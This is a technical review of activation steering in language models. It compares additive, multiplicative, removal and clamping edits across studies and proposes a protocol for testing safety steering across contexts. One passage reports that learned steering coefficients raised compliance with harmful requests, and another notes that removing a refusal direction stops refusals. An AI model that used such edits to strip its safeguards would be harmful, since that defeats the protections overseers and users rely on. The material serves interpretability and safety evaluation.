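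The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the inputs had a negative slope, meaning the vector made the intended answer less likely. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found the same on Llama 2 7B Chat with 36 datasets. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

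Tan and colleagues also kept the questions and the vector the same but added user or system instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions mostly stayed easy to steer, but the slopes were lower on average, particularly in Qwen1.5 14B Chat. Vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings.

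A gain below 1 could explain a lower average slope, but a positive gain can't turn a positive slope into a negative one. At least two other mechanisms can. One occurs in a gated MLP, where each unit's output is its gate multiplied by another factor. A push that opens the gate raises the output if that factor is positive and lowers it if the factor is negative. This is still multiplication, but it can change the sign of the response as well as its size.

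The other possibility is that the vector has constant effects that add together. Suppose it adds 1 nat to the answer that matches the trait and 1.5 nats to the word "Yes". Steering then raises the matching answer's log-odds by 2.5 nats when that answer is "Yes" and lowers them by 0.5 nats when it is "No". The slopes fall into two groups with opposite signs, even though both effects are constant and nothing is multiplied.

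Tan and colleagues found that in some datasets much of the variation in slope depended on whether the matching answer was "Yes" or "No", or option A or B, while in others most of it remained unexplained. The source of this bias is unclear, because they had balanced the answers when they computed the vectors, which should have cancelled a simple preference for one word. In Bigelow and colleagues' question sets, "Yes" was the matching answer for half the questions, so averaging over a set would largely hide such a bias.

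In Braun (2025), *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis, the same 36 datasets serve to find out why some behaviours are easier to steer than others. Braun examined the individual activation differences that contrastive activation addition averages into a steering vector. Two measures predicted how large and how reliable the vector's effect would be:

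- **Directional agreement** is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector.
- **Separability** is the distance between the mean activations for matching and non-matching answers along the steering direction, divided by their typical spread along it.

If inputs differed only in gain, their differences would point the same way and vary in length. Braun found that the lengths, relative to each dataset's average, varied about as much in datasets that were easy to steer as in those that were hard to steer. The directions, however, agreed well in the easy datasets and poorly in the hard ones. This suggests that gain is not the main reason steering fails on some behaviours. Braun's explanation is that a single straight direction approximates those behaviours poorly. However, all the measurements come from one layer of one model and would not detect a gain that arises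 in later layers.

If a push adds the same log-odds to every item, their ranking stays the same, so a changed ranking is evidence against a uniform shift. Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, studied words such as "some", which strongly suggests "not all", and "warm", which rarely suggests "not hot". The same push made the stronger reading more common in four models, but the rankings with and without steering had a rank correlation of almost zero. This is weak evidence about gain because Cho edited the activations after extracting them and compared them by cosine similarity, so the later layers never processed the edits.

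### One neuron edit in eighteen contexts

In a small case study, a single edit had some effects that were nearly constant across contexts and others that varied with context. Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, used eighteen different wordings to ask Qwen3-4B to choose a number between 1 and 30. Just before the answer, they added 1.82 to the activation of one neuron in a late MLP block and measured how much the log-probability of each number changed.

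The edit had a similar effect in every context. It lowered the log-odds of 17 against 15 in all eighteen, by 0.28 nats on average. To predict the result for one prompt, Huang and Liu took the median change from the other seventeen and added it to that prompt's log-probabilities. This reduced the prediction error by 89% compared with assuming no change. Two prompts accounted for most of the total change and so largely determine that figure, but the median reduction per prompt was 96%.

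The constant-shift prediction was wrong in the only case where the most likely answer changed. For one prompt, 17 initially led 15 by 0.39 nats. A constant shift would have left 17 ahead by 0.11 nats, but the edit moved the log-odds by 0.42 nats, about one and a half times the usual amount, and the model answered 15. With every other wording, 17 and 15 were at least 3 nats apart, so a shift of this size couldn't have reversed their order. The small initial gap therefore mattered more than the change in slope. Huang and Liu chose this prompt for closer study because its answer had switched, so it doesn't show how often such switches happen.

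Larger changes in context had larger effects. Setting the same neuron to zero lowered the log-odds of 17 against 15 in all twelve prompts that asked for a number up to 30 and raised them in all twelve that asked for one up to 40. The median changes were −1.47 and +1.46 nats. The size of the edit and the text before the answer also differed between the two ranges, so the range may not be the only cause.

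They separately compared ordinary requests with requests to give every number an equal chance. They set the neuron to the same value under both and measured how the log-probabilities of the nine possible leading digits responded to small changes around that value. For Qwen3-4B, the best single gain relating the two responses was 0.74. They attribute 38% of the change in response to a change in its shape, meaning how the effect was distributed over the digits, which no single gain can reproduce.

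Most of this difference arose in later MLP blocks. Holding their outputs at the values from the unedited run removed 95% to 97% of the squared difference between the two instructions in the three Qwen3 models tested. Comparisons between number ranges are consistent with this. The table shows the average cosine between the neuron's effects in seven ranges, first for its direct contribution to the output and then for its full effect after all later layers had responded.

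| Model | Direct effect | Full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.996 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 0.993 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.998 | 0.78 |

The direction of the neuron's direct contribution was almost the same in every range, but the direction of its full effect varied more. Holding the later MLP outputs fixed removed 60% to 85% of the difference between ranges. Blocking only ten late neurons, chosen for their effect on the output, removed 2% to 20%, so the context-dependent part of the effect seems to be spread over many units.

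For the prompt that switched, Huang and Liu also compared two ways of partly undoing the edit in a later attention layer. One replaced the output of a single head, and the other replaced the outputs of the remaining 31. Both immediately added about 0.02 nats to the log-odds of 7 against 5 as the second digit. By the end of the model, the first had added 0.153 nats and the second 0.034. When they held the last two MLP outputs fixed, the 0.119-nat gap shrank to 0.0025. Two pushes with about the same immediate effect on the logits can therefore have very different final effects, depending on how later MLP blocks respond.

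### When the push is far larger than a prompt's effect

A slope measured with large pushes may not apply to changes of the size that prompts produce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compares pushes of both sizes. The pushes were function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. A Qwen model had to put verbs in the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish.

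Each test prompt came in two versions. In one, the demonstrations paired every input with its correct output. In the other, the same outputs were shuffled among the inputs, so the demonstrations no longer showed the task. The natural change is the difference between the last token's activations in the two versions at the chosen layer. Shih and colleagues then edited runs on the shuffled prompts and measured how much each edit raised the log-odds of the right answer. As a reference, they replaced the last token's activation at the chosen layer and every later one with its value from the correct prompt. This gives the same output as the correct prompt, so the table shows each edit's effect as a share of the effect of correct demonstrations.

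| Edit to the run on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation from the correct prompt, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At full strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, and it had almost no effect when scaled down to natural size.

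The small effect at natural size doesn't by itself contradict the additive account. If the effect were proportional to the push's length, a push 1/77 as long would have 1/77 of the effect, or 0.007 in Qwen, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. In Llama, the same calculation predicts 0.032, about twice the measured value. But the result shows that the vector and the demonstrations work differently. Copying the correct prompt's own activation into one layer also had almost no effect, so the demonstrations must act largely through what later layers add or through other tokens.

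Successful steering is therefore weak evidence about how prompts work. Bigelow and colleagues' equation can predict the combined effect of examples and steering on behaviour even if the two act through different parts of the model. Successful steering also doesn't show that only one direction works. Braun and colleagues made vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. The vectors worked about equally well on average, though the cosine similarity between two of them could be as low as 0.07. In Shih and colleagues' Qwen tests, three other structured directions of the same length, including another task's function vector, worked at least as well as the correct task's vector, with effects between 0.61 and 0.67. In Llama, only the correct vector had a large effect.

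Shih and colleagues studied one task and one layer in each model and chose both because steering had a strong effect there, so the ratios of 77 and 26 may be unusual. Anyone running a slope test can check this by measuring the natural change first and including pushes of that size.

### An edit that later steps use correctly

In the same paper, Shih and colleagues describe an edit whose effect depends on context as it should. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. From any state, the next move either keeps the bit or flips it.

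The researchers let the model read a correct record up to some state, then edited the activation at the token that showed the hidden bit. They changed the activation along 16 directions so that it represented the opposite bit, while the written token stayed the same. If the model used the edited value, it would apply the next move to that value instead of the written one. It did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in another. Edits of the same rank in random directions, or in directions at right angles to the chosen ones, had the same effect on only about 2% of items.

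A fixed push towards one answer could not have produced this result, because when Shih and colleagues kept the edited state and changed the next move, the model's answer usually changed to match. In another control, they inserted an activation from a real sequence that had a different answer. The model followed the current move on 80% of items and gave the other sequence's answer on 20%. Mistral 7B gave similar results.

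If we write the two values of the bit as 1 and −1, a move that keeps the bit multiplies it by 1 and a move that flips it multiplies it by −1:

next bit = move × current bit

Changing the current bit from −1 to 1 raises the next bit after a "keep" move and lowers it after a "flip" move. A slope test would find slopes of opposite sign in the two contexts. This reversal shows that the model is using the edited value, though an experimenter who didn't know the rule might call the edit unreliable.

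A function vector for the same task produced the intended next state on 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for editing the bit. These success rates were similar, but the two edits changed the activation in different ways, since at most 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that held the bit. In the word tasks, Shih and colleagues also relabeled the outputs while keeping the underlying task the same. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse with them, and part of it stayed tied to the original words.

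## Choosing whether to add, scale, remove or clamp

Most edits along a single direction of an activation fit one formula:

h′ = h + (c·h + b) d

Here h is the activation, d is a direction of length one, c is a vector and b is a number. The bracket is the steering coefficient, which is the same for every input if c is zero and otherwise depends on the activation.

The edit changes only the signal along d, which is initially s = d·h. Fixed addition sets c to zero. Removal sets c = −d and b = 0, which subtracts exactly the existing signal. Scaling the signal by a gain g sets c = (g − 1)d and b = 0. Clamping the signal to a level t sets c = −d and b = t. With a learned c, the coefficient can depend on any part of the activation.

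### One activation, five edits

Suppose d is (1, 0, 0). The table shows the result of each of the five edits on the activation (2, 3, 6), whose signal along d is 2, and on a second activation.

| Edit | c | b | (2, 3, 6) becomes | (−1, 2, 2) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | 0 | 4 | (6, 3, 6) | (3, 2, 2) |
| Remove | −d | 0 | (0, 3, 6) | (0, 2, 2) |
| Gain of 3 | 2d | 0 | (6, 3, 6) | (−3, 2, 2) |
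| Clamp to 6 | −d | 6 | (6, 3, 6) | (6, 2, 2) |
| Learned coefficient | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | (6, 3, 6) | (2, 2, 2) |

Every edit except removal turns the first activation into (6, 3, 6), but each gives a different result on the second. A team that tuned the edits on one prompt would have no reason to prefer any of the four, and would see the differences only in another context.

The differences come from how c relates to d. If c is kd plus a part c⊥ at right angles to d, the new signal is

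s′ = (1 + k)s + c⊥·h + b

The factor 1 + k is the gain on the existing signal. It is 1 for addition, g for scaling, and 0 for removal and clamping, which erase all variation along d. The learned c in the table is perpendicular to d, so the edit that uses it has a gain of 1, and the second dimension sets the size of the shift. Any of these edits can also change the activation's length, which rescales the other signals through RMSNorm.

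### When each edit is suitable

Addition can create a signal where there was none, and it preserves the differences between inputs. It suits changes that every input needs in about the same amount, such as a more formal tone, but it works poorly when the signal starts at very different levels across inputs.

A gain suits a signal that already appears in the right contexts but at the wrong strength. If a model represents danger correctly but refuses too rarely, turning up its danger signal would have little effect on harmless requests. A gain can't help when the model fails to recognize a dangerous request, because the signal is zero and scaling leaves it at zero. Turning up a signal with the wrong sign makes the error larger, as in the table, where −1 became −3.

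A gain needs the right zero point as well. Suppose the danger signal averages 5 on harmless text and 8 on dangerous requests. A gain of 2 raises these to 10 and 16, so harmless text ends up with a stronger danger signal than dangerous requests had before. Scaling only the difference from the harmless average m avoids this:

c = (g − 1)d and b = (1 − g)m

With g = 2 and m = 5, the levels become 5 and 11. McAdams and Maunsell's slope-and-intercept test needed the same correction for the undriven firing rate.

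Removal is useful for testing whether a model relies on a signal, or for disabling a harmful one. But it sets the signal to zero, which may be an unusual value. In the danger example, removal would put every input at least 5 below its usual level, so clamping to 5 would be a more neutral way to disable the signal.

Clamping holds an activation at the same level in every context, which makes it attractive for safety work. The level is fixed only at the edited layer, though, and later layers can still respond differently depending on context. Clamping also erases the difference between an activation of 5 in one context and 8 in another, and refusing the right requests may depend on that difference.

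A learned coefficient suits behaviours that need different amounts of steering at different tokens. It requires examples of the desired output, and it may not work on inputs unlike those examples. The formula doesn't limit the coefficient's size, so an activation with an unusually large norm could produce a very large steering adjustment.

### Learning the coefficient

In April 2026, Hsu and colleagues tested learned coefficients in contextual linear activation steering. For each task, they trained a probe (a classifier that reads activations) on 50 to 200 labelled prompts and took the steering direction d from it. They started with b and c (their "sensing vector") at zero, which leaves the model unedited, then adjusted both at every layer to make ten example answers more likely. The model's weights and d stayed fixed. The prompts didn't mention the task, so the edit had to supply it.

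The eleven tasks included writing C++ solutions, translating into Chinese or French, solving maths problems step by step, shifting sentiment, refusing unsafe requests and complying with harmful ones. The table gives average scores out of 100 on 50 new prompts per task. DSAS (dynamically scaled activation steering) is an earlier adaptive method.

| Coefficient and direction | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
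|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, probe direction | 58.9 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 88.0 |
| Fixed, probe direction | 51.3 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| DSAS, probe direction | 49.0 | 67.7 | 75.4 | 76.6 |
| Learned, random direction | 46.5 | 72.4 | 63.1 | 65.6 |
| Fixed, random direction | 22.9 | 32.0 | 24.7 | 35.6 |

Learning the coefficient raised the average score by 8 to 21 points over fixed steering. On Llama 3.1 8B, learning it took an average of 195 seconds, compared with 3,910 seconds to search for a good fixed coefficient. The search was slower because it had to generate and grade new text for every candidate value.

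The learned coefficient's improvement over fixed steering varied by task. Averaged over the four models, the score rose from 42 to 76 on step-by-step maths and from 43 to 65 on translation, but only from 86 to 87.5 on positive sentiment. On ornate vocabulary, fixed steering did better, 82 to 77. Fixed steering already scored 95.0 on refusing unsafe requests, which left little room for improvement, and the learned coefficient scored 94.5. On complying with harmful requests, the learned coefficient raised the score from 62 to 80. In these tests, it helped more with removing refusals than with adding them.

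Hsu and colleagues also compared the method with two kinds of fine-tuning, both using rank one and the same ten examples. LoRA adds a trained low-rank matrix to a weight matrix, and ReFT trains a low-rank edit to the activations. The averages leave out compliance with harmful requests, where neither kind of fine-tuning worked.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
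|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned coefficient | 58.3 | 86.3 | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| LoRA | 62.4 | 78.8 | 82.9 | 77.9 |
| ReFT | 65.1 | 76.8 | 73.7 | 84.9 |
| Fixed coefficient | 52.5 | 64.0 | 74.6 | 75.1 |

Some of the improvement over fixed steering may come from something other than using context. The fixed method used one coefficient for all layers, while the learned method could use a different strength at each layer and was trained directly on example answers. When Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant vectors at every layer, those vectors did almost as well on the trait benchmark as their input-dependent replacements for prompts.

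The DSAS results show that adapting to the input isn't enough to improve steering. DSAS multiplies one overall coefficient by the output of a second probe, which estimates whether steering is needed. It scored about the same as fixed steering, and slightly worse on three of the four models when directions were computed as a difference of means. Hsu and colleagues suggest that DSAS learns when to steer but not how strongly, and that its single coefficient can't adapt to activations whose lengths differ between layers.

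The results for random directions are a reason for more caution. On Qwen2.5 7B, a learned coefficient along a random direction scored 72.4, higher than fixed steering along the probe's direction. On the other three models it scored 5 to 11 points lower than fixed steering, but random directions were competitive with probe directions on six of the eleven tasks. Steering a single coordinate at each layer gave similar results.

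This is possible because later layers respond to most directions in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 trained numbers in its sensing vectors, so training can make almost any d carry a useful signal to the later layers. A high score after training is therefore no evidence that d represents the intended behaviour. This matters to a team that also wants to use d as a monitor. Averaged over layers, the probe directions detected the relevant concept with 93% to 97% accuracy, while the Gaussian random directions reached 66% to 68%. LoRA's and ReFT's learned directions were only slightly better than the random directions, at 68% to 74%.

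A learned coefficient can also steer parts of the same answer differently. In one example, Hsu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B produce structured data with three fields. The same steering directions moved the sentiment of two fields in opposite ways and left the third, a copied field, unchanged, whereas a fixed coefficient would have pushed all three the same way.

### When the direction has to change

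Changing the coefficient can't correct a direction that is wrong for the input. Braun found that activation differences pointed in less consistent directions for behaviours that were hard to steer, which suggests choosing both the direction and the coefficient for each input.

*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with attention heads. For each head, it clustered the activations from examples that showed the desired behaviour and, separately, those from examples that violated it. It then paired the clusters so that the directions from undesired to desired were as similar as possible. For a new input, the method uses either the nearest cluster's direction or the one best aligned with the current activation.

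The method beat the best fixed-direction baseline by 9.9% on average on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always answering "I don't know". The method doesn't fit the formula above, because d depends on h. It also takes more work to check, because a team has to test several directions and the rule that chooses between them.

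### Direct comparisons of scaling and adding

In *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024) compared scaling and adding in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In one of their two synthetic tasks, the prompt made a false claim, for example that the capital of Germany is Paris, and then asked for the capital. They trained edits that could push the answer towards either Berlin or Paris without disturbing the probabilities of other tokens.

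One edit multiplied the activation vector at each chosen layer and token by a learned number, while the other added a learned vector at the same places. Across many training settings, the two offered similar trade-offs between changing the answer and leaving other tokens alone. Scaling needed far fewer parameters because it learns one number per vector. Editing one vector per token in each layer of GPT-2 XL for a 19-token prompt takes 912 multipliers, compared with 1,459,200 numbers for added vectors.

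At one shared setting, however, scaling was much less effective than adding vectors. On a measure where 0 is perfect, scaling scored −1.57 on new prompts, compared with −0.12 for added vectors. Making each multiplier depend on the activation improved scaling's score to −0.30. All three methods did poorly on a reworded prompt, scoring between −2.10 and −2.66. Scaling can only strengthen, weaken or reverse vectors that the model already produces. Its success elsewhere suggests that those vectors were often enough for simple choices between two tokens.

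*Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, published in February 2026, separates the choice of edit from the choice of where to make it. Its method, AUSteer, scales at most 100 dimensions. To choose them, the researchers ran the model on pairs of good and bad answers, counted how often each dimension was higher for the good answer, and kept the dimensions that differed most consistently in either direction. A dimension that was higher for the good answer in 90% of pairs got a gain of 1 + 0.9α, and one that was lower in 90% got 1 − 0.9α, where α sets the overall strength.

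They then replaced one part of the method at a time. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's average accuracy on five commonsense and maths tasks.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No steering | 78.21 |
| Scale the chosen dimensions | 83.96 |
| Scale them all with equal strength | 83.04 |
| Add a fixed vector to the chosen dimensions | 82.05 |
| Scale random dimensions | 79.08 |

Adding a fixed vector gave two thirds of the improvement that scaling gave, while scaling random dimensions gave only 15%. Choosing the right dimensions therefore mattered more than whether to scale or add.

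AUSteer's gains don't change with context either. Each dimension's gain is set in advance, though the size of the resulting change depends on the input. The counting rule can also push negative activations the wrong way. Suppose a dimension is typically −1 for good answers and −3 for bad ones. Because it is higher for good answers, it gets a gain above 1, but a gain of 1.5 would turn −2 into −3, the typical value for bad answers. Scaling the difference from a suitable baseline would avoid this.

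*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) found no reliable benefit from either scaling up or adding in models trained on both images and text. The study edited the signal along the direction between the average text representation and the average visual one while the models answered text-only questions. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from editing the early layers.

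| Edit | Chameleon 7B, spatial | Chameleon 7B, logic | Qwen3-VL 8B, coloured objects | Qwen3-VL 8B, logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | −22.0 | −2.0 | −28.7 | +1.3 |
| Gain of 1.3 | −15.3 | +0.7 | +3.3 | −2.0 |
| Gain of 1.5 | −30.7 | −14.0 | +2.7 | +2.0 |
| Gain of 2 | −37.3 | −35.3 | −67.3 | −44.0 |
| Smaller addition | −4.7 | −4.7 | – | – |
| Larger addition | −24.0 | −9.3 | – | – |

On tasks that relied on the direction, only scaling in Qwen3-VL improved accuracy, by up to 3.3 points, or five questions out of 150. The effects of removal differed more from those of scaling and adding when the edits were limited to layer 8 of that model. Removal then lowered accuracy on the coloured-objects task by 75.7 points, from 82.2%, but neither scaling up nor adding changed any score by more than 1.2 points.

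Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model already uses this signal at or near capacity. If so, removing the signal can show that it is necessary even though strengthening it wouldn't help. Similarly, even if removing a refusal direction stops refusals, strengthening it might not make the model refuse more dangerous requests.

The results for Chameleon are weaker evidence. Its unedited accuracy was 37.3% on the spatial task and 35.3% on the logic task, below the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. The model must often have failed to give a valid answer, so some of the changes may reflect that failure rather than its reasoning.

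In another Chameleon experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed the signal at layer 5 and then added a fixed amount of the same direction at layer 6. This recovered 8.0 of the 13.2 points lost. Random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the recovery does not show that the added vector restored specific information.

### Setting the angle and the length separately

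Adding a fixed vector to an activation changes both its direction and its length. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separated these effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using tests of truthfulness, toxicity and two sentiment datasets.

They first trained probes to detect each concept from the full activation, from the activation rescaled to length one, or from its length alone. The probes on full and rescaled activations did about equally well, while those on length alone did close to chance. For these concepts, the information lay mostly in the activation's direction, so multiplying the whole activation by one number would do little to steer them. A gain along d can steer them because it changes the angle between the activation and d.

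The cosine of that angle is the signal along d divided by the activation's length. Several of Aparin and Gaintseva's edits set this cosine to the same target γ at every token. This is like clamping, but it fixes the signal as a share of the activation's length instead of as an absolute amount. The table shows three such edits to the activation (2, 3, 6), with d = (1, 0, 0) and γ = 0.7.

| Edit | Result | Length |
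|---|---|---|
| None (cosine 0.29) | (2, 3, 6) | 7.0 |
| Add along d until the cosine is 0.7 | (6.58, 3, 6) | 9.4 |
| Rotate and keep the length | (4.90, 2.24, 4.47) | 7.0 |
| Rotate, then lengthen by 20% | (5.88, 2.68, 5.37) | 8.4 |

The first of these edits leaves the 3 and the 6 unchanged, while rotation at constant length reduces both by a quarter. Researchers have proposed rotation as a safer alternative to addition because it keeps activations at their normal length. But Aparin and Gaintseva found that at high targets, keeping the length fixed could sharply raise perplexity, a sign of less fluent text. A modest increase in length lowered perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the concept the edit was meant to control. At γ = 0.7, lengthening by 20% gave the lowest perplexity in every comparison. That was the largest increase they tried, so the best value may be higher.

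One suggested explanation for why lengthening the activation helps is that it leaves more capacity for information other than the steered concept. RMSNorm makes this less likely as a direct effect. All three edited activations point in the same direction, so after normalization the next block receives practically the same input from each. Their lengths matter only when later blocks add outputs to them. An output of length 3 at right angles to the activation turns it by 23 degrees if the activation has length 7, but by only 20 degrees if it has length 8.4. Lengthening may therefore help by reducing the influence of later blocks, whose outputs could be less suitable after such a strong edit. Researchers could test this by scaling down those outputs instead of lengthening the activation.

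Intervention strength is easier to compare by cosine than by steering coefficient, especially where activation lengths vary, which they did much more in Gemma than in the Llama and Qwen models. But like clamping, fixing the cosine removes differences between tokens that the model may need.

### Scaling the weights permanently

A team can also build a gain into the model's weights. *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAIN, which replaces a weight matrix W with SW, where S is a diagonal matrix of learned gains. GAIN scales the attention output matrix, and a larger version, GAIN-FFN, also scales the hidden units of the MLP.

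In April 2026, they reported training models on eight kinds of text, one after another, including medical abstracts, financial text and fiction, and then measuring perplexity on the earlier kinds. The table shows the average change from the original model's perplexity, so a negative number means the model still predicted the earlier text better than before any of this training.

| Model | GAIN-FFN | LoRA |
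|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | −12.9% | +17.9% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.0% | +28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −6.6% | +36.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | −8.8% | +24.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | −8.1% | +19.5% |

LoRA learned each new kind of text better than GAIN-FFN did. In GPT-2 Large, it lowered perplexity on new text by 21.4% on average, compared with 17.9% for GAIN-FFN. But when the two learned new text about equally well, GAIN-FFN did better on earlier text. With a lower learning rate and more steps, LoRA lowered perplexity on new text by 17.6% and raised perplexity on the earlier text to 7.2% above the original model's.

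Yao and colleagues explain this by arguing that scaling keeps a layer's outputs within the space the original matrix could reach, while LoRA adds new directions and so causes forgetting. Their proof that scaling preserves this space is correct. However, a square matrix of full rank already reaches every point in its output space, so LoRA cannot add any new directions. The attention output matrix in GPT-2 Large is square, and trained matrices of this kind usually have full rank.

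They also state that diagonal scaling leaves a matrix's singular vectors unchanged. These are the perpendicular directions along which the matrix only stretches its input before rotating the result. A small example shows that this isn't true in general:

W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]], S = diag(2, 1), SW = [[2, 2], [0, 1]]

W stretches inputs most along (0.53, 0.85), while SW stretches them most along (0.66, 0.75). Scaling turns this direction by almost 10 degrees. Both matrices have full rank, so the outputs of each cover the whole plane.

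Yao and colleagues' own measurements also contradict the statement. If scaling left the singular vectors unchanged, the ten strongest directions before and after training would overlap perfectly, scoring 1. The overlap was 0.91 for GAIN-FFN and 0.88 for GAIN, compared with 0.53 for LoRA. LoRA's overlap may be lower partly because it changed the weights more, by 24% of their original size, compared with 10% for GAIN-FFN and 14% for GAIN.

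Other results show that preserving the output space is neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent forgetting. At ten times the normal learning rate, GAIN-FFN made perplexity on earlier text 13.5% worse than the original model's, although it still only scaled existing units. Yao and colleagues call this instability rather than true forgetting because some gains had become negative, but a user would still see a model that had become worse at earlier tasks. LoRA retained earlier text well when they mixed in a few stored examples of it. Its perplexity on that text was 13.7% better than the original model's, compared with 13.4% for GAIN-FFN in the same experiment, and it also learned the new text better.

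A more likely explanation is that a gain changes a unit's output only when the unit is already active. If medical text relies on hidden units that are mostly quiet for fiction, scaling those units will barely affect fiction. LoRA can still change the output on inputs that leave those units quiet. The gains learned separately for five kinds of text were nearly uncorrelated, with correlations of 0.14 or less, which fits this explanation. Overlap between kinds of text may also help. Between 20% and 40% of the variation in the gains was shared by all five, and keeping only that part preserved 81% of the benefit to text the model hadn't trained on.

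These experiments don't compare a gain with the fixed additive shift of a steering vector. LoRA adds a matrix to the weights, so the change it makes to a layer's output depends on the layer's input. Unlike a learned steering coefficient, GAIN's factors stay the same for every prompt after training. This makes GAIN suitable for adapting a model permanently, but the tests measured perplexity and performance on general benchmarks, not whether the model kept refusing dangerous requests. The entries of S would have to depend on the input for GAIN to strengthen a safety behaviour only in dangerous contexts.

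## Checking that a safety intervention holds across contexts

A team that proposes a steering vector as a safeguard can usually show that it works on the prompts they tuned it on. Whoever approves it also needs to know how much the effect varies elsewhere. A test for that purpose could follow these steps:

1. Define the behaviour as log-odds, such as those of refusing against complying. Set a minimum for dangerous requests and a maximum for harmless ones.
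2. Choose contexts that resemble the intended use, including different system prompts, long conversations, several languages and agent formats, in which the model calls tools and reads their output.
3. Put the same dangerous and harmless requests into every context.
4. Run the slope test described earlier in each context, fitting one dose-response line for dangerous requests and another for harmless ones.
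5. Work out which doses meet both limits in each context, and whether any dose meets them in all contexts.
6. Report the worst context as well as the mean.
7. Measure side effects at the dose the team will actually use.

The log-odds of an answer's first word are cheap to compute, but the answer can change course later. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes recovered in the middle of an answer while the steering was still on, at a rate of 3.8%, compared with less than 1% for other models. The test should therefore grade complete answers too. If a request gets r refusals and s other answers, one can estimate the log-odds as

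ln((r + 0.5) / (s + 0.5))

Adding one half to each count keeps the log-odds estimate finite when one count is zero. For 176 refusals in 200 answers, the estimate is 1.97 nats, with a standard error of about 0.22. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.3, so a gap of 0.3 nats between two contexts could easily be chance.

### Contexts that can change the result

Some of the test conversations should be about the same subject as the test requests. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones, even when the prompt told the model to answer with the opposite of the truth. They then replayed scripted conversations to the model. In one it discussed its own consciousness, and in another it described the spiritual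 power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. True and false answers to general science questions mostly stayed in place along this direction, but answers to questions about the conversation's topic swapped sides.

Testing only general questions would have made the direction look stable. Testing only a small model might also have missed the problem, because the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 changed little. In separate experiments, Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering edit could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. The protocol should therefore flag any context where the slope changes sign.

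*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) found that an agent format could strengthen a steering vector's effect at one dose and weaken it at another in the same model. A comparison between agent and chat formats therefore needs to test several doses.

The examples used to compute a vector can also make it specific to one kind of text. In a test from *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, about 90% of the examples came from one topic. The resulting vector pointed largely along that topic's direction (cosine 0.85), and its steering score fell by 46%. After a projection that suppresses variation shared with other concepts, the vector kept 88% of its original score. An approver should ask which texts the team used to compute the vector, and include other topics in the test.

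The team has to repeat the test when the model changes. Liu and Sreedhar found in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM* that a direction that controlled cognitive biases in an instruction-tuned model didn't transfer cleanly to a related model trained for reasoning, even though both had the same architecture.

### One dose in two contexts

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose one unit of steering adds 0.8 nats to the log-odds of refusal in chat but only 0.3 nats in long conversations. Changing the log-odds by 2 nats then takes 2.5 units of steering in chat and 6.7 in long conversations. Suppose also that, without steering, the log-odds of refusal in both contexts are 1 nat for dangerous requests and −5 nats for harmless ones. Finally, assume steering has the same effect on both kinds of request within each context. The table shows how often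 the model would refuse.

| Dose | Dangerous, chat | Dangerous, long conversation | Harmless, chat | Harmless, long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2.5 | 95% | 85% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 3.6 | 98% | 89% | 11% | 2.0% |
| 6.7 | 99.8% | 95% | 58% | 4.7% |

A dose of 3.6 raises the log-odds by 2 nats on average, but by 2.9 in chat and 1.1 in long conversations. The average meets the target, so reporting it alone hides that the model would still comply with 11% of dangerous requests in long conversations. The dose that works in long conversations makes the model refuse more than half of harmless requests in chat.

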